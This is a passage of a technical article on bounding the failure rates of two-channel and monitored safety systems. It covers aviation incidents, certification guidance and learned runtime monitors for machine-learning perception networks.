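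If ten earlier products have each handled 10,000 demands without a failure, the doubt about 90% falls from 5% to 2.1%. With fifty such products, it falls to 0.05%. Running the ten products for a million demands each makes almost no difference, because an imperfect product would almost certainly have failed within the first 10,000.

A success rate of 90% only supports a q of 0.1, though. For a q of 0.01, the relevant doubt starts at 10% and falls to 7.1% with ten products and 5.3% with fifty. More products would barely reduce it further, because in the worst case 5% of the prior lies just below a success rate of 99% and nearly all the rest exactly at 99%. An assessor who states only one of the two beliefs learns nothing in the worst case. These figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that imperfect products fail often enough to be noticed. If their pfd is 10⁻⁶, ten products with 10,000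 demands each only reduce the 5% doubt to 4.96%.

Zhao and colleagues present this model as an illustration and think few manufacturers will have many similar products to show. Such a record can support a proof, but it cannot by itself establish a q of 10⁻² or 10⁻³.

### Almost perfect channels

For a plant that will see a limited number of demands, a tiny pfd is as good as perfection. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker property, quasi-perfection. A channel is quasi-perfect if its pfd is at most a small number ε, chosen so that the channel will probably never fail during its working life. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years must survive 100 demands, and an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives it a 99% chance of surviving them all.

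If q is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, then

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − q) + p × q.

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect, since the system cannot fail more often than B. The second term is unchanged, and setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

Testing can now reduce q almost to zero, because the assessor no longer has to distinguish perfection from a tiny pfd. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with starting figures loosely based on the 1986 experiment. They set ε at 10⁻⁶ and suppose that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴. If B handles ten million demands without failure, the assessor can be at least 85% confident in a system pfd of about 10⁻⁶. An assessor who insists on true perfection can claim a system pfd of only 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ with the same confidence.

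The gain appears only when the number of demands is well above 1/ε. With 100,000 demands in the same example, the two methods give almost the same bound. Once B has handled ten million demands without failure, A is hardly needed for the argument, because the zero-failure rule supports a pfd of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for B alone at 95% confidence. Like C, ε limits what the assessor can claim. An ε of 10⁻⁴ may be enough for the lifetime of one reactor, but it cannot support a system pfd of 10⁻⁷.

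### When the doubts about the channels are linked

An assessor can allow for every possible link between the doubts instead of putting the links into C. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, derive bounds that need only separate beliefs about p and q. One of their rules is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that p × q is below 10⁻⁸. The product can be 10⁻⁸ or higher only if at least one claim is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however the doubts are linked.

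This result gives no information about the remaining 15%. A safety case that needs the expected pfd has to include that doubt, which makes the bound much worse. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, ε is 10⁻⁷, and the assessor is 95% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that q is at most 10⁻². The expected system pfd is then only guaranteed to be below about 0.05. In the worst case, both claims are wrong together, A always fails and B is certainly faulty.

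The bound improves greatly if the assessor can also set limits that are certain to hold. If p is certainly no higher than 10⁻³ and q certainly no higher than 0.1, the expected system pfd is at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of this is the 5% chance that both main claims are wrong multiplied by the two limits. The limits work like the backup claims for aircraft, and the bound is just as sensitive to doubt about them. If there were a 1% chance that both limits were wrong, the bound would rise to about 0.01.

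### What happens when one channel fails

The results so far assume that neither channel fails during testing. In *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, Popov (2021) examined what happens when one does. Popov turned the assumptions behind the product bound into a prior distribution and updated it with white-box data, which record each channel's failures, instead of black-box data, which record only failures of the whole system.

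In Popov's example, B has a 50% chance of being imperfect and A has an expected pfd of about 10⁻³. After the system handles 5,000 demands, with A failing once while B works, the calculation gives a 100% probability that B is perfect and that the system will never fail. This is because the calculation assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does. B worked on a demand on which A failed, so under this assumption it cannot be faulty.

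No assessor should believe this. The assumption of complete overlap is the least favourable one before A fails, but it becomes the most favourable one afterwards. If a faulty B would instead fail on only 30% of the demands that defeat A, seeing B work when A failed would only reduce the probability that B is imperfect from 50% to about 41%, leaving aside the evidence from the other demands.

If B fails once while A works, the calculation correctly rules out perfection for B, and B no longer gets any credit. An assessor with only black-box data would miss B's failure. Because the system handled the demand safely, the assessor would count it as a success and become more confident in the system.

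Popov concludes that the prior is too brittle for practical use. This criticism does not apply to the product bound, which uses complete overlap only to limit an unknown factor for given values of p and q. The mistake is to treat complete overlap as the assessor's belief and then learn from data as if it were true. An assessor can still use the bound after A has failed, but must update p and q by another method. The records must also show each channel's failures separately.

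### Objections to the bound

Littlewood and Rushby argue that q, the probability that a channel is imperfect, can be a frequency in the same sense as a pfd. It is the proportion of imperfect channels among all those that the same process might have produced for the same problem. A q of 10⁻³ can therefore be meaningful even though a particular channel either contains a fault or does not. The whole population is unobservable, as is the infinite series of demands that defines a pfd.

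This answers the question of meaning, but one of the two numbers is much harder to support with evidence than the other. Testers can run thousands of demands and see the result of each, but there are few comparable channels, and a channel that has never failed may still be imperfect. A reviewer of the 2017 paper also doubted that assessors who won't commit to a full prior would commit to two points of one, given the legal consequences of a mistake. Zhao and colleagues replied that an assessor who cannot support even those beliefs should refuse to make the claim. Their reply is sound, but it means that the method will sometimes produce no result.

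Another objection is that a fault-free program can implement a wrong requirement. The definition of perfection partly answers this. If B's specification alone has an error that matters for safety, B is imperfect and q covers the error. If both channels rely on the same wrong requirement, C covers it. In their 2009 report, Littlewood and Rushby accept that wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in many safety-critical systems. They expect fewer such mistakes in a simple safety channel, whose requirements come directly from the safety case.

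An incident from 2005 shows the effect such a mistake can have. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft's logic had rated one of two faulty fuel computers the healthier and put it in charge, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of when a fuel computer counts as healthy. This objection leaves the formula valid, but it means that the largest term in the bound, C, has the least support from proof and testing.

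The bound also gives no credit for a faulty B, which would probably still catch many of A's failures. If p and q are both 10⁻³ and a faulty B would fail on only 30% of the demands on which A fails, this credit would reduce the product term from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁷. With C at 10⁻⁵, however, the whole bound would only fall from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.03 × 10⁻⁵. The credit matters more when the evidence for B is weak. If q is 0.5, it would reduce the bound from about 5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. To claim it, the assessor would have to show how often a faulty B fails together with A, which the product bound was meant to make unnecessary.

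## How much does a simple, verified monitor reduce the failure rate?

Either channel of the Sizewell protection system can make the plant safe by shutting down the reactor. An aircraft's fuel system and flight controls, however, have to keep working until it lands. For such systems, engineers often pair a complex primary channel with a simple monitor. Littlewood and Rushby extended their product bound to this design, with one bound for failures the monitor misses and another for its false alarms.

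### The bound for undetected failures

The channels of a protection system act only on demand, but the primary of a monitored system operates continuously and may at some point do something dangerous. Only the monitor can raise an alarm. When it does, other systems ignore the primary's output, so a wrong output becomes a missing one. A missing output can also be dangerous, so something else has to take over. This arrangement suits aircraft, which already carry multiple engines, air data sources and important computers in case one fails.

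Because there are no separate demands, the bound is a rate. Let f be the primary's rate of dangerous failures per hour, and q the probability that the monitor is imperfect, which here means that it could miss such a failure. In a short interval of δ hours, the primary fails with probability fδ. A perfect monitor would detect the failure, so a failure can go undetected only if the monitor is imperfect:

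P(undetected failure) ≤ P(primary fails and monitor is imperfect) = fδ × q.

The two events are independent for the same reason as in the product bound, and we again assume that an imperfect monitor prevents no failures. Dividing by δ gives a failure rate of at most f × q.

The assessor does not know f or q, and uses the expected values F_A and P_B1 instead. The primary and the monitor may also share equipment, such as a fuel gauge, whose failure can mislead both. Littlewood and Rushby collect such failures in a separate rate, M₁, and exclude them from the other two terms. This gives

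rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1.

Suppose F_A is 10⁻⁵ per hour, P_B1 is 10⁻³ and M₁ is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The bound is then 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 500 times lower than the failure rate without the monitor. The table shows how the bound changes as M₁ grows.

| M₁ (per hour) | Failure rate without monitor | Bound with monitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 times |
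| 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 500 times |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 92 times |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 times |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 times |

A better monitor cannot make up for unreliable shared equipment. If M₁ is 10⁻⁶, reducing P_B1 from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ lowers the bound by less than 1%.

M₁ is also hard to support with evidence. By the zero-failure rule, supporting an F_A of 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 failure-free hours, but an M₁ of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million. Littlewood and Rushby expect that suitable design can make M₁ small. Engineers understand hardware failures fairly well, but sensor systems also contain software. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, which Littlewood and Rushby attribute to a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor data, in software that had no diverse backup.

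Like the product bound, the figure of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is partly an average over the monitors that the developers might have built. The term F_A × P_B1 contributes 0.1 expected failures over 10 million fleet hours. Because every aircraft of one type carries the same monitor, this average combines a 99.9% chance of none with a 0.1% chance of up to about 100.

The formula has no equivalent of C, the allowance for linked doubts about two channels. Littlewood and Rushby consider it unnecessary because the primary is a complex system built to detailed requirements, whereas the monitor makes a simple, direct check of a safety property. This seems too optimistic. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers misunderstood the hazard, in which case F_A would be 10⁻⁴ and P_B1 would be 0.1. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, five times the whole bound in the example. An assessor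 who cannot rule out such a link should add a term for it.

### False alarms and their cost

Only the monitor can cause a false alarm, so the quality of the primary does not help here. The monitor also needs a second probability of imperfection, P_B2, because a monitor that never misses a failure can still raise false alarms. (One that sounds continuously misses nothing.) If F_B2 is the rate of false alarms that an imperfect monitor would produce, and M₂ the rate of those caused by shared equipment, then

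rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2.

To compare the two kinds of failure, Littlewood and Rushby give each a cost, c₁ for an undetected failure and c₂ for a false alarm:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2).

Suppose an undetected failure causes a loss of 1,000 units and a false alarm a loss of 1. Without the monitor, the risk in the example is about 10⁻² units per hour. With the monitor, undetected failures contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵. If M₂ is 10⁻⁸ and both P_B2 and F_B2 are 10⁻³, false alarms add 10⁻⁶.

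If nobody has tested the monitor for false alarms and a faulty monitor might raise one every hour, false alarms contribute 10⁻³, fifty times as much as undetected failures. If each false alarm also causes a loss of 100 units instead of 1, the bound on the risk is 0.1, ten times the risk without a monitor.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest three remedies. The developers can aim for a much smaller P_B2, such as 10⁻⁶. They can test the monitor to support a small F_B2, since about 3,000 hours without a false alarm are enough for a rate of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Or they can make the response to an alarm mild, such as a warning that lets the pilots follow the usual troubleshooting procedure.

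The formula also leaves out cases where the monitor correctly raises an alarm but the takeover fails. If the backup fails on one in a thousand of the occasions when the primary has failed, this adds 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or another 10⁻⁸ per hour, to the failure rate. The one-in-a-thousand figure has to hold in the conditions that made the primary fail, which may also be difficult for the backup.

### A fuel emergency and a blank display

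In the A340 fuel emergency of 2005, the fuel computer in charge could not command the pumps, and the warning system ignored the backup low-fuel alarm because one fuel computer still seemed to work. According to the *Report on the Incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, automatic fuel transfer between tanks had stopped almost eight hours before the first engine lost power. The crew received no warning from the fuel system in that time, and their display still showed the total fuel on board.

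A monitor that compared the fuel computer's commands with its requirements would have detected no error, because the commands were correct. The investigators later bench-tested the fuel computers, the warning computers and the units that supplied the backup alarm, and found no faults in any of them. The failure was visible only in the state of the whole system, where some tanks were running dry and others were not.

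Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored the distribution of fuel among the tanks. This would have revealed the problem early in the flight, and they think it unlikely to cause false alarms. They suspect the designers let the warning system ignore the backup alarm to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers normally had better data. But this made the alarm depend on the equipment it was supposed to check, and such dependence belongs in M₁ in the formula. The European aviation regulator's *Airworthiness Directive 2006-0287* (EASA, 2006) covered modifications to both the fuel control system and the warning computer.

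The A340 also shows that frequent false alarms, besides being disruptive, can make real faults easier to miss. Each fuel computer compared a command process with a monitoring process, and the two often disagreed only because their clocks were not synchronised. According to the AAIB, crews no longer had to log a single fault if a reset cleared it, and maintenance staff released the aircraft if a reset and self-test succeeded. They would have treated a real fault the same way if a reset could hide it.

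In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet. During the upset, a monitor that was working as specified blanked the main flight displays for two to three seconds, leaving the pilots with only the standby instruments. The US accident investigators' *Safety Recommendation* (NTSB, 1998) explains that the display computers checked how fast the measured roll angle, pitch angle and airspeed were changing. They treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of unreliable data, which triggered a reset and self-test. The data were accurate, because the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

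The NTSB (1997) attributed the upset to the crew, who let the speed fall too low and then did not recover from the stall properly. The blank displays did not cause the upset, but they left the pilots without information when they most needed it. One passenger was seriously injured. The NTSB recommended changing the software so that it would not reset during an upset.

### The property needs its own claim

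For a monitor like the one on Flight 903, the false-alarm bound could be almost zero, because P_B2 covers only departures from the specified property. But a high roll rate is an unreliable sign of bad data, however well the monitor detects high roll rates. Littlewood and Rushby use "fidelity" to mean the match between a property and the event it stands for. They argue that fidelity is a matter of reliability rather than perfection, because a property may indicate the event well on one occasion and badly on another.

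The bound can include this. Let v be the share of the primary's dangerous failures that do not violate the monitored property, or violate it too late for anyone to respond. A failure then goes undetected if it is one of these, or if the monitor is imperfect, so

rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × (P_B1 + v).

In the example, a v of 1% raises the bound from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and a v of 10% raises it to about 10⁻⁶. A proof that the monitor has no faults would then hardly lower the bound, because v is much larger than P_B1. If the property has nothing to do with the hazard, v is 1 and the monitor gives no protection.

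It is difficult to show that v is small. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻³, engineers would need about 3,000 representative failures of the primary, all of which violated the property in time. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, collecting them would take 300 million hours. Engineers can inject faults in a simulator instead, but only the kinds they have thought of.

False alarms need a similar allowance for the rate at which safe operation or accurate data violate the property. Flight 903 shows that this rate alone is not enough. Roll rates above 40 degrees per second are very rare in airline service, and Airbus told the NTSB that it knew of no earlier reset during an upset. But nearly all such false alarms would occur in an emergency, so c₂ has to be the cost of losing the displays then, not on an ordinary flight.

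Changing the threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher roll-rate limit, the displays would have stayed on, but more bad data would have reached the pilots. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that any monitor of this kind would have been good enough for Flight 903. They suggest other designs, including checksums. A checksum is a number sent with the data that no longer matches if the data change on the way. It tests directly for corrupted data, and a steep roll does not affect it.

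Fidelity can also conflict with independence. A monitor with its own sensors has a smaller M₁, but those sensors may be worse than the primary's. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal by Jha and colleagues that monitors should use the primary's inputs for this reason. On the A340, a monitor of fuel distribution would probably have relied on the same gauges as the fuel computers, whereas the AAIB wanted a low-fuel warning independent of both the control system and the gauges. An aircraft could monitor both fuel distribution and fuel level, since the two properties fail in different ways.

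### From the safety case to a running monitor

Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking monitored properties from the safety case instead of the software requirements. Critical aircraft software usually meets its written requirements, so a monitor that checks them will seldom find anything. The mistakes are often in the requirements, or arise only when several components work together. Requirements also tend to list tasks, such as pumping fuel when a tank reaches a certain level, whereas a safety case contains conditions that must always hold, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel. A monitor can check these conditions without knowing how the primary is meant to achieve them.

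The safety case should already show that the primary meets these conditions, so the monitor is redundant if that argument is sound. The monitor protects against mistakes in the argument, but not against hazards that the safety case omits, because nobody will have written a property for it to check.

In the field of runtime verification, tools can generate a monitor from a property that engineers have stated in a formal language. For the fuel system, the property might be that no engine's tank stays below a given level for more than ten minutes while other tanks hold plenty of fuel. The tool turns this into a program that reads the gauges, tracks the time and raises an alarm as soon as the property is violated. Littlewood and Rushby note that monitors generated this way can be provably correct for the stated property. This removes most coding errors from P_B1 but does not reduce v.

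Two projects have tried this approach on aircraft. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes monitors, specified in the language Lola, for unmanned aircraft at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The engineers also used the specifications to analyse flight logs and find faults during development, which saved time. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a monitor for Volocopter's electric aircraft. The specification remained stable throughout development, but the engineers had to connect the monitor separately to log files, test rigs and the aircraft. They put these connections in a separate layer so they could change them without modifying the generated core.

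For an assessor, that layer is part of the monitor. If it delivers an altitude in feet to a property written in metres, even a provably correct core will produce wrong results, so P_B1 must also cover the layer. Running the same specification on recorded flights is an easy way to look for false alarms, if the recordings include unusual situations.

### What aircraft guidance allows

Aircraft guidance has long let developers use a strong monitor to justify a weaker primary. The main document is ARP4754, published by the engineering society SAE International. It assigns each function a development assurance level from A to E, with A requiring the most rigorous development. A function that needs level A can consist of a level C primary and a level A monitor. Fenn and colleagues explain that this arrangement mainly protects against wrong outputs, and is sufficient only if losing the function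 is a smaller concern. Otherwise, the designers also need a backup, normally at level A.

Assurance levels describe how carefully people develop and check a system, and do not translate into values of F_A or P_B1. Littlewood and Rushby nevertheless think their bound could provide a formal basis for the rules. Fenn and colleagues list the conditions for using a level C primary in this way, and several correspond to terms in the bound. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the primary in all operating conditions, which amounts to requiring v to be zero. No failure of the primary may cause the monitor to fail, which removes one contribution to M₁. Designers who have already lowered the primary's level because another system can replace it cannot lower it again because of the monitor.

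Fenn and colleagues think that a monitor may be able to be independent of a machine-learned primary, but they doubt that developers can meet the other requirements. There is no agreed way to assure such a primary even to level C, or to establish its failure rate. It is also unclear how a simple monitor could recognise every wrong output of a primary such as a vision system. Many of the monitors proposed for this are themselves machine-learned. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) still recommends considering safety monitors for automated road vehicles, because they reduce the trust needed in the learned components.

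The current revision of ARP4754 is ARP4754B, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). Eric Peterson of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then vice chair of the responsible committee, told Aerospace America that it was a general update to correct points that readers might misinterpret. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* likewise says the core principles are unchanged. A companion document on safety assessment, ARP4761A, now has an appendix on assigning assurance levels.

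The revision also puts more emphasis on testing for unintended behaviour when engineers integrate the systems. SAE International's *Constructing a Development Assurance Plan for Integrated Systems* (2026) supplements this part, because planning across system boundaries still needs more guidance. The A340's fuel problem arose across the boundaries between its fuel computers, pumps and warning system.

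### The standard for run-time assurance

ASTM's newer *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, goes further and allows a primary that was not developed to aviation standards at all. It covers what it calls run-time assurance and is meant for unmanned aircraft, though it may also apply to aircraft with pilots. The primary can be a neural network or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. Everything around it needs assurance: an input manager that checks incoming data, the monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions that take over when the monitor selects them.

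The standard uses two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safe behaviour, and crossing it is a failure. The monitor acts at an inner limit, which has to leave enough time to detect the problem, switch to the recovery function and recover. Moving the inner limit further in gives more time but causes more false alarms, so the standard recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate. They should also stop the system from switching rapidly between the primary and recovery functions.

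Designers must also work out the system's coverage, the set of operating conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. They may use the system only within this coverage. In the earlier example, if an aircraft spent 1% of its time outside the coverage and the primary failed no more often there than elsewhere, this would add 10⁻⁷ undetected or unrecoverable failures per hour, five times the original bound.

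A ground collision avoidance system, a type in service on American F-16 fighters, is one of the standard's examples. The pilot is the unassured primary and flies the aircraft almost all the time. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, the system switches control to an autopilot, which flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The monitored property, an imminent collision with the ground, is very close to the hazard.

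Under the standard, designers also should not use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the primary. The bound supports this advice. If an unassured primary fails once in 100 hours instead of once in 100,000, the term F_A × P_B1 rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ per hour with the same monitor. The recovery function then has to work about once every 100 hours.

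## What can be claimed when the monitor is itself a learned model?

The bound for a monitored system gives credit only for a monitor that may be perfect. Engineers support a claim of possible perfection by proving that the monitor meets its specification. But nobody can write a complete specification for a neural network that must recognise, say, the images in which another network will miss a pedestrian. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why learned models lack formal safety guarantees. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) adds that formal verification of large networks is not practical. A single observed miss also disproves perfection, and learned monitors miss failures even in ordinary tests. The probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound is no lower than the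 failure rate of the primary alone.

### The probability of a miss, given a failure

An assessor can still start from an identity that is always true. If f is the primary's rate of dangerous failures, and m is the probability that the monitor misses a failure, given that the primary has failed, then

rate of undetected failures = f × m.

If f is 10⁻⁵ per hour and m is 1%, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Researchers often report the monitor's coverage, which is 1 − m.

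The miss rate on an ordinary test set usually differs from m. Suppose a monitor recognises 99% of blurred images. If the primary handles blur well but fails to detect people in unusual poses, the 99% figure is almost no help in estimating m. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, explain that coverage can be defined only for a specified primary, or population of primaries, because the primary's errors determine what the monitor has to detect.

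Even a test that uses only failures of the primary can give the wrong coverage if those failures occur in different situations from real ones. The primary in the earlier example fails on a tenth of the hard 1% of demands and never on the rest, so its pfd is 10⁻³. Engineers inject failures on hard and ordinary demands in proportion to how often each occurs. The monitor catches 99% of the failures on ordinary demands and 50% of those on hard ones, for an average coverage of 98.5%. Multiplying the primary's pfd by the 1.5% of failures missed gives an undetected pfd of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. But all the real failures occur on hard demands, where the monitor misses half, so the true figure is 5 × 10⁻⁴, over thirty times higher.

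Popov and Strigini express the error as a covariance, as in the models of two diverse channels:

P(undetected failure) = p × (1 − average coverage) − Cov(difficulty, coverage).

If the monitor does worst where the primary fails most, the covariance is negative and the simple product is too low. The covariance could also be positive, so the product is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Two learned models may well do badly on the same inputs, given the measured correlations between AI models' errors.

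### Three hundred failures

To estimate m directly, testers need a sample of the primary's failures. If the monitor catches all n failures, the zero-failure rule bounds m at about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 failures give a bound of 1%. One miss among the 300 raises the bound to 1.6%.

The failures must be independent and come from real use. If a detector misses the same pedestrian in 300 consecutive video frames, that counts as one failure.

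At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a primary takes 30 million hours to produce 300 failures. Testing the system as a whole for a rate of 10⁻⁷ also takes 30 million failure-free hours. The times match because collecting 3/m failures at rate f takes 3/(f × m) hours. Estimating the two factors separately therefore saves time only if engineers can produce failures faster than they occur in real operation, by simulation or fault injection.

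Whether such failures are representative depends on their cause. Popov and Strigini think testers can measure a computer's protection against cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind, since this makes faults more frequent without much changing their mix. Injected design faults, however, may have nothing in common with the real ones, in which case the coverage in service could in principle be anything from 0 to 1. Adding smoke, glare or noise to a camera image is like the radiation test only if such disturbances cause most of the primary's real failures, in about the same proportions as in the test.

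### When the primary improves

Improving the primary leaves fewer failures on which to test the monitor. If the primary's failure rate falls to 10⁻⁶ per hour, collecting 300 failures would take about 300 million hours. The remaining failures may also be harder to catch. Suppose a primary fails 100 times in a million hours, and the monitor catches 90 of these failures and misses 10. Retraining the primary then removes 80 of the failures the monitor caught. The primary now fails only 20 times in a million hours, but the monitor still misses 10 of those failures, so its miss rate m has risen from 10% to 50%. An assessor who kept the old m would expect only 2 undetected failures.

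Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this effect in a driving simulator. They saved a neural-network controller at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. The monitor, which did not change, used ordinary rules to detect obstacles in lidar data and braked if a crash was near. To measure its coverage, the researchers replayed each drive and checked whether the monitor could have prevented the crash.

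Between the first and last versions, the controller's crash rate in default traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.29 per kilometre, while the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%. The table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest when driving without a monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
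| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the fifth version of the controller was safer than the second without the monitor but less safe with it. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often without the monitor and 18% more often with it. An assessor who used the monitor coverage measured with the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's accident rate by an average of 39% across the four traffic levels.

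These cars crashed every few kilometres, and the five versions came from a single course of training, so the figures cannot be applied to real vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that the effect can occur. Anyone who reuses an old coverage figure in a safety argument is assuming that the effect does not occur, and the experiment shows that this assumption needs evidence.

According to Popov and Strigini, improving a component is certain not to harm the system only if the change corrects some failures without causing any on demands that the component used to handle. Retraining a neural network is not guaranteed to meet this condition. With a perfect monitor the problem would disappear, because m would be zero for every primary.

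### What monitors of perception networks look for

Many monitors for perception networks rely on out-of-distribution detection, which recognises inputs unlike the training data. Some measure how far the network's internal features for a new image lie from those of the nearest training images. Others use an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary images, and raise an alarm if it reconstructs the new image badly. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. For example, a perception network may recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat but miss one in an ordinary street scene.

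A monitor can also use estimates of the network's uncertainty. The simplest such monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence in its answer falls below a threshold. It misses errors that the network makes with high confidence, as neural networks often do.

Consistency checks compare outputs with each other or with simple physical expectations. For example, a pedestrian should not vanish between two video frames, and a car should not become a bicycle. Such a check can't reveal a pedestrian whom the network never detected.

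*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates these methods by the threat they address. For a system that finds the runway during landing, one monitor could check that the aircraft is within its permitted operating conditions, a second that the image resembles the training data, and a third that the model is likely to be right about this image. Only the last task matches the definition of m. A network can learn this task from examples of the primary's successes and failures. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), for instance, is a small neural network that takes the primary's internal activations as input.

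### Measuring the gain and the cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for such monitors. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes. Residual hazard is what remains, compared with a system whose perception is perfect. Availability cost is the useful operation lost because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor, so

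share of hazard remaining = residual hazard / (safety gain + residual hazard).

If every failure is equally serious and false alarms do no harm, this share is m. Guerin and colleagues calculated the measures for three systems, using two definitions of hazard for each. The table omits the classifier's second definition, which treats every image with altered brightness as hazardous, even if the classifier labels it correctly. The last column follows from their figures.

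| System and definition of hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazard remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with auto-encoder monitor: wrong label | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 43% |
| Image classifier with monitor of its own features: wrong label | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 77% |
| Pedestrian detector: detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 24% |
| Pedestrian detector: accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
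| Drone landing: unsafe candidate site | 0.805 | 0.195 | not measured | 20% |
| Drone landing: safety of the chosen site | 0.108 | 0.212 | not measured | 66% |

The availability cost shows whether a monitor recognises errors or just rejects many images. The monitor that used the classifier's own features caught 23% of the wrong labels but also rejected 23% of the correct ones, which is no better than rejecting images at random. The auto-encoder caught 57% of the errors and rejected 45% of the correct labels, which is only a little better than chance. Guerin and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the measures, not to show the best available performance.

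The pedestrian detector was tested in 53 runs of a simulated car, with disturbances such as smoke, glare and faulty pixels. The monitor looked good when judged by detection errors, but it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car spent 80% less time moving. Part of that reduction comes from the test's design, because each run ended when the monitor first stopped the car. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in only eight runs (15%), and the monitor missed four of them, which gives a 95% upper bound on m of 81%.

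The drone example shows why the share of hazard remaining can differ from m. The drone's monitor checks possible emergency landing sites. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a safe site can therefore cause harm, and the safety gain on some images was negative. Counting only the unsafe sites that the monitor accepted would leave out this harm.

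### Recent results with learned monitors

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict when a widely used object detector would miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a warning. They tested it on 2,693 photographs containing people, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

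Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. It found 84.5% of those in the images that the new monitor accepted. With three standard out-of-distribution monitors, it found only about 65%, presumably because the test photographs resembled the training data and gave these monitors little to detect.

The 84.5% limits m, although it is not the monitor's coverage. The detector missed 35.7% of all the people and 15.5% of those in accepted images, so at most 43% of the people it missed were in accepted images. The monitor would therefore reduce the number of people missed without warning by a factor of at least 2.3, provided the system responds safely to every alarm.

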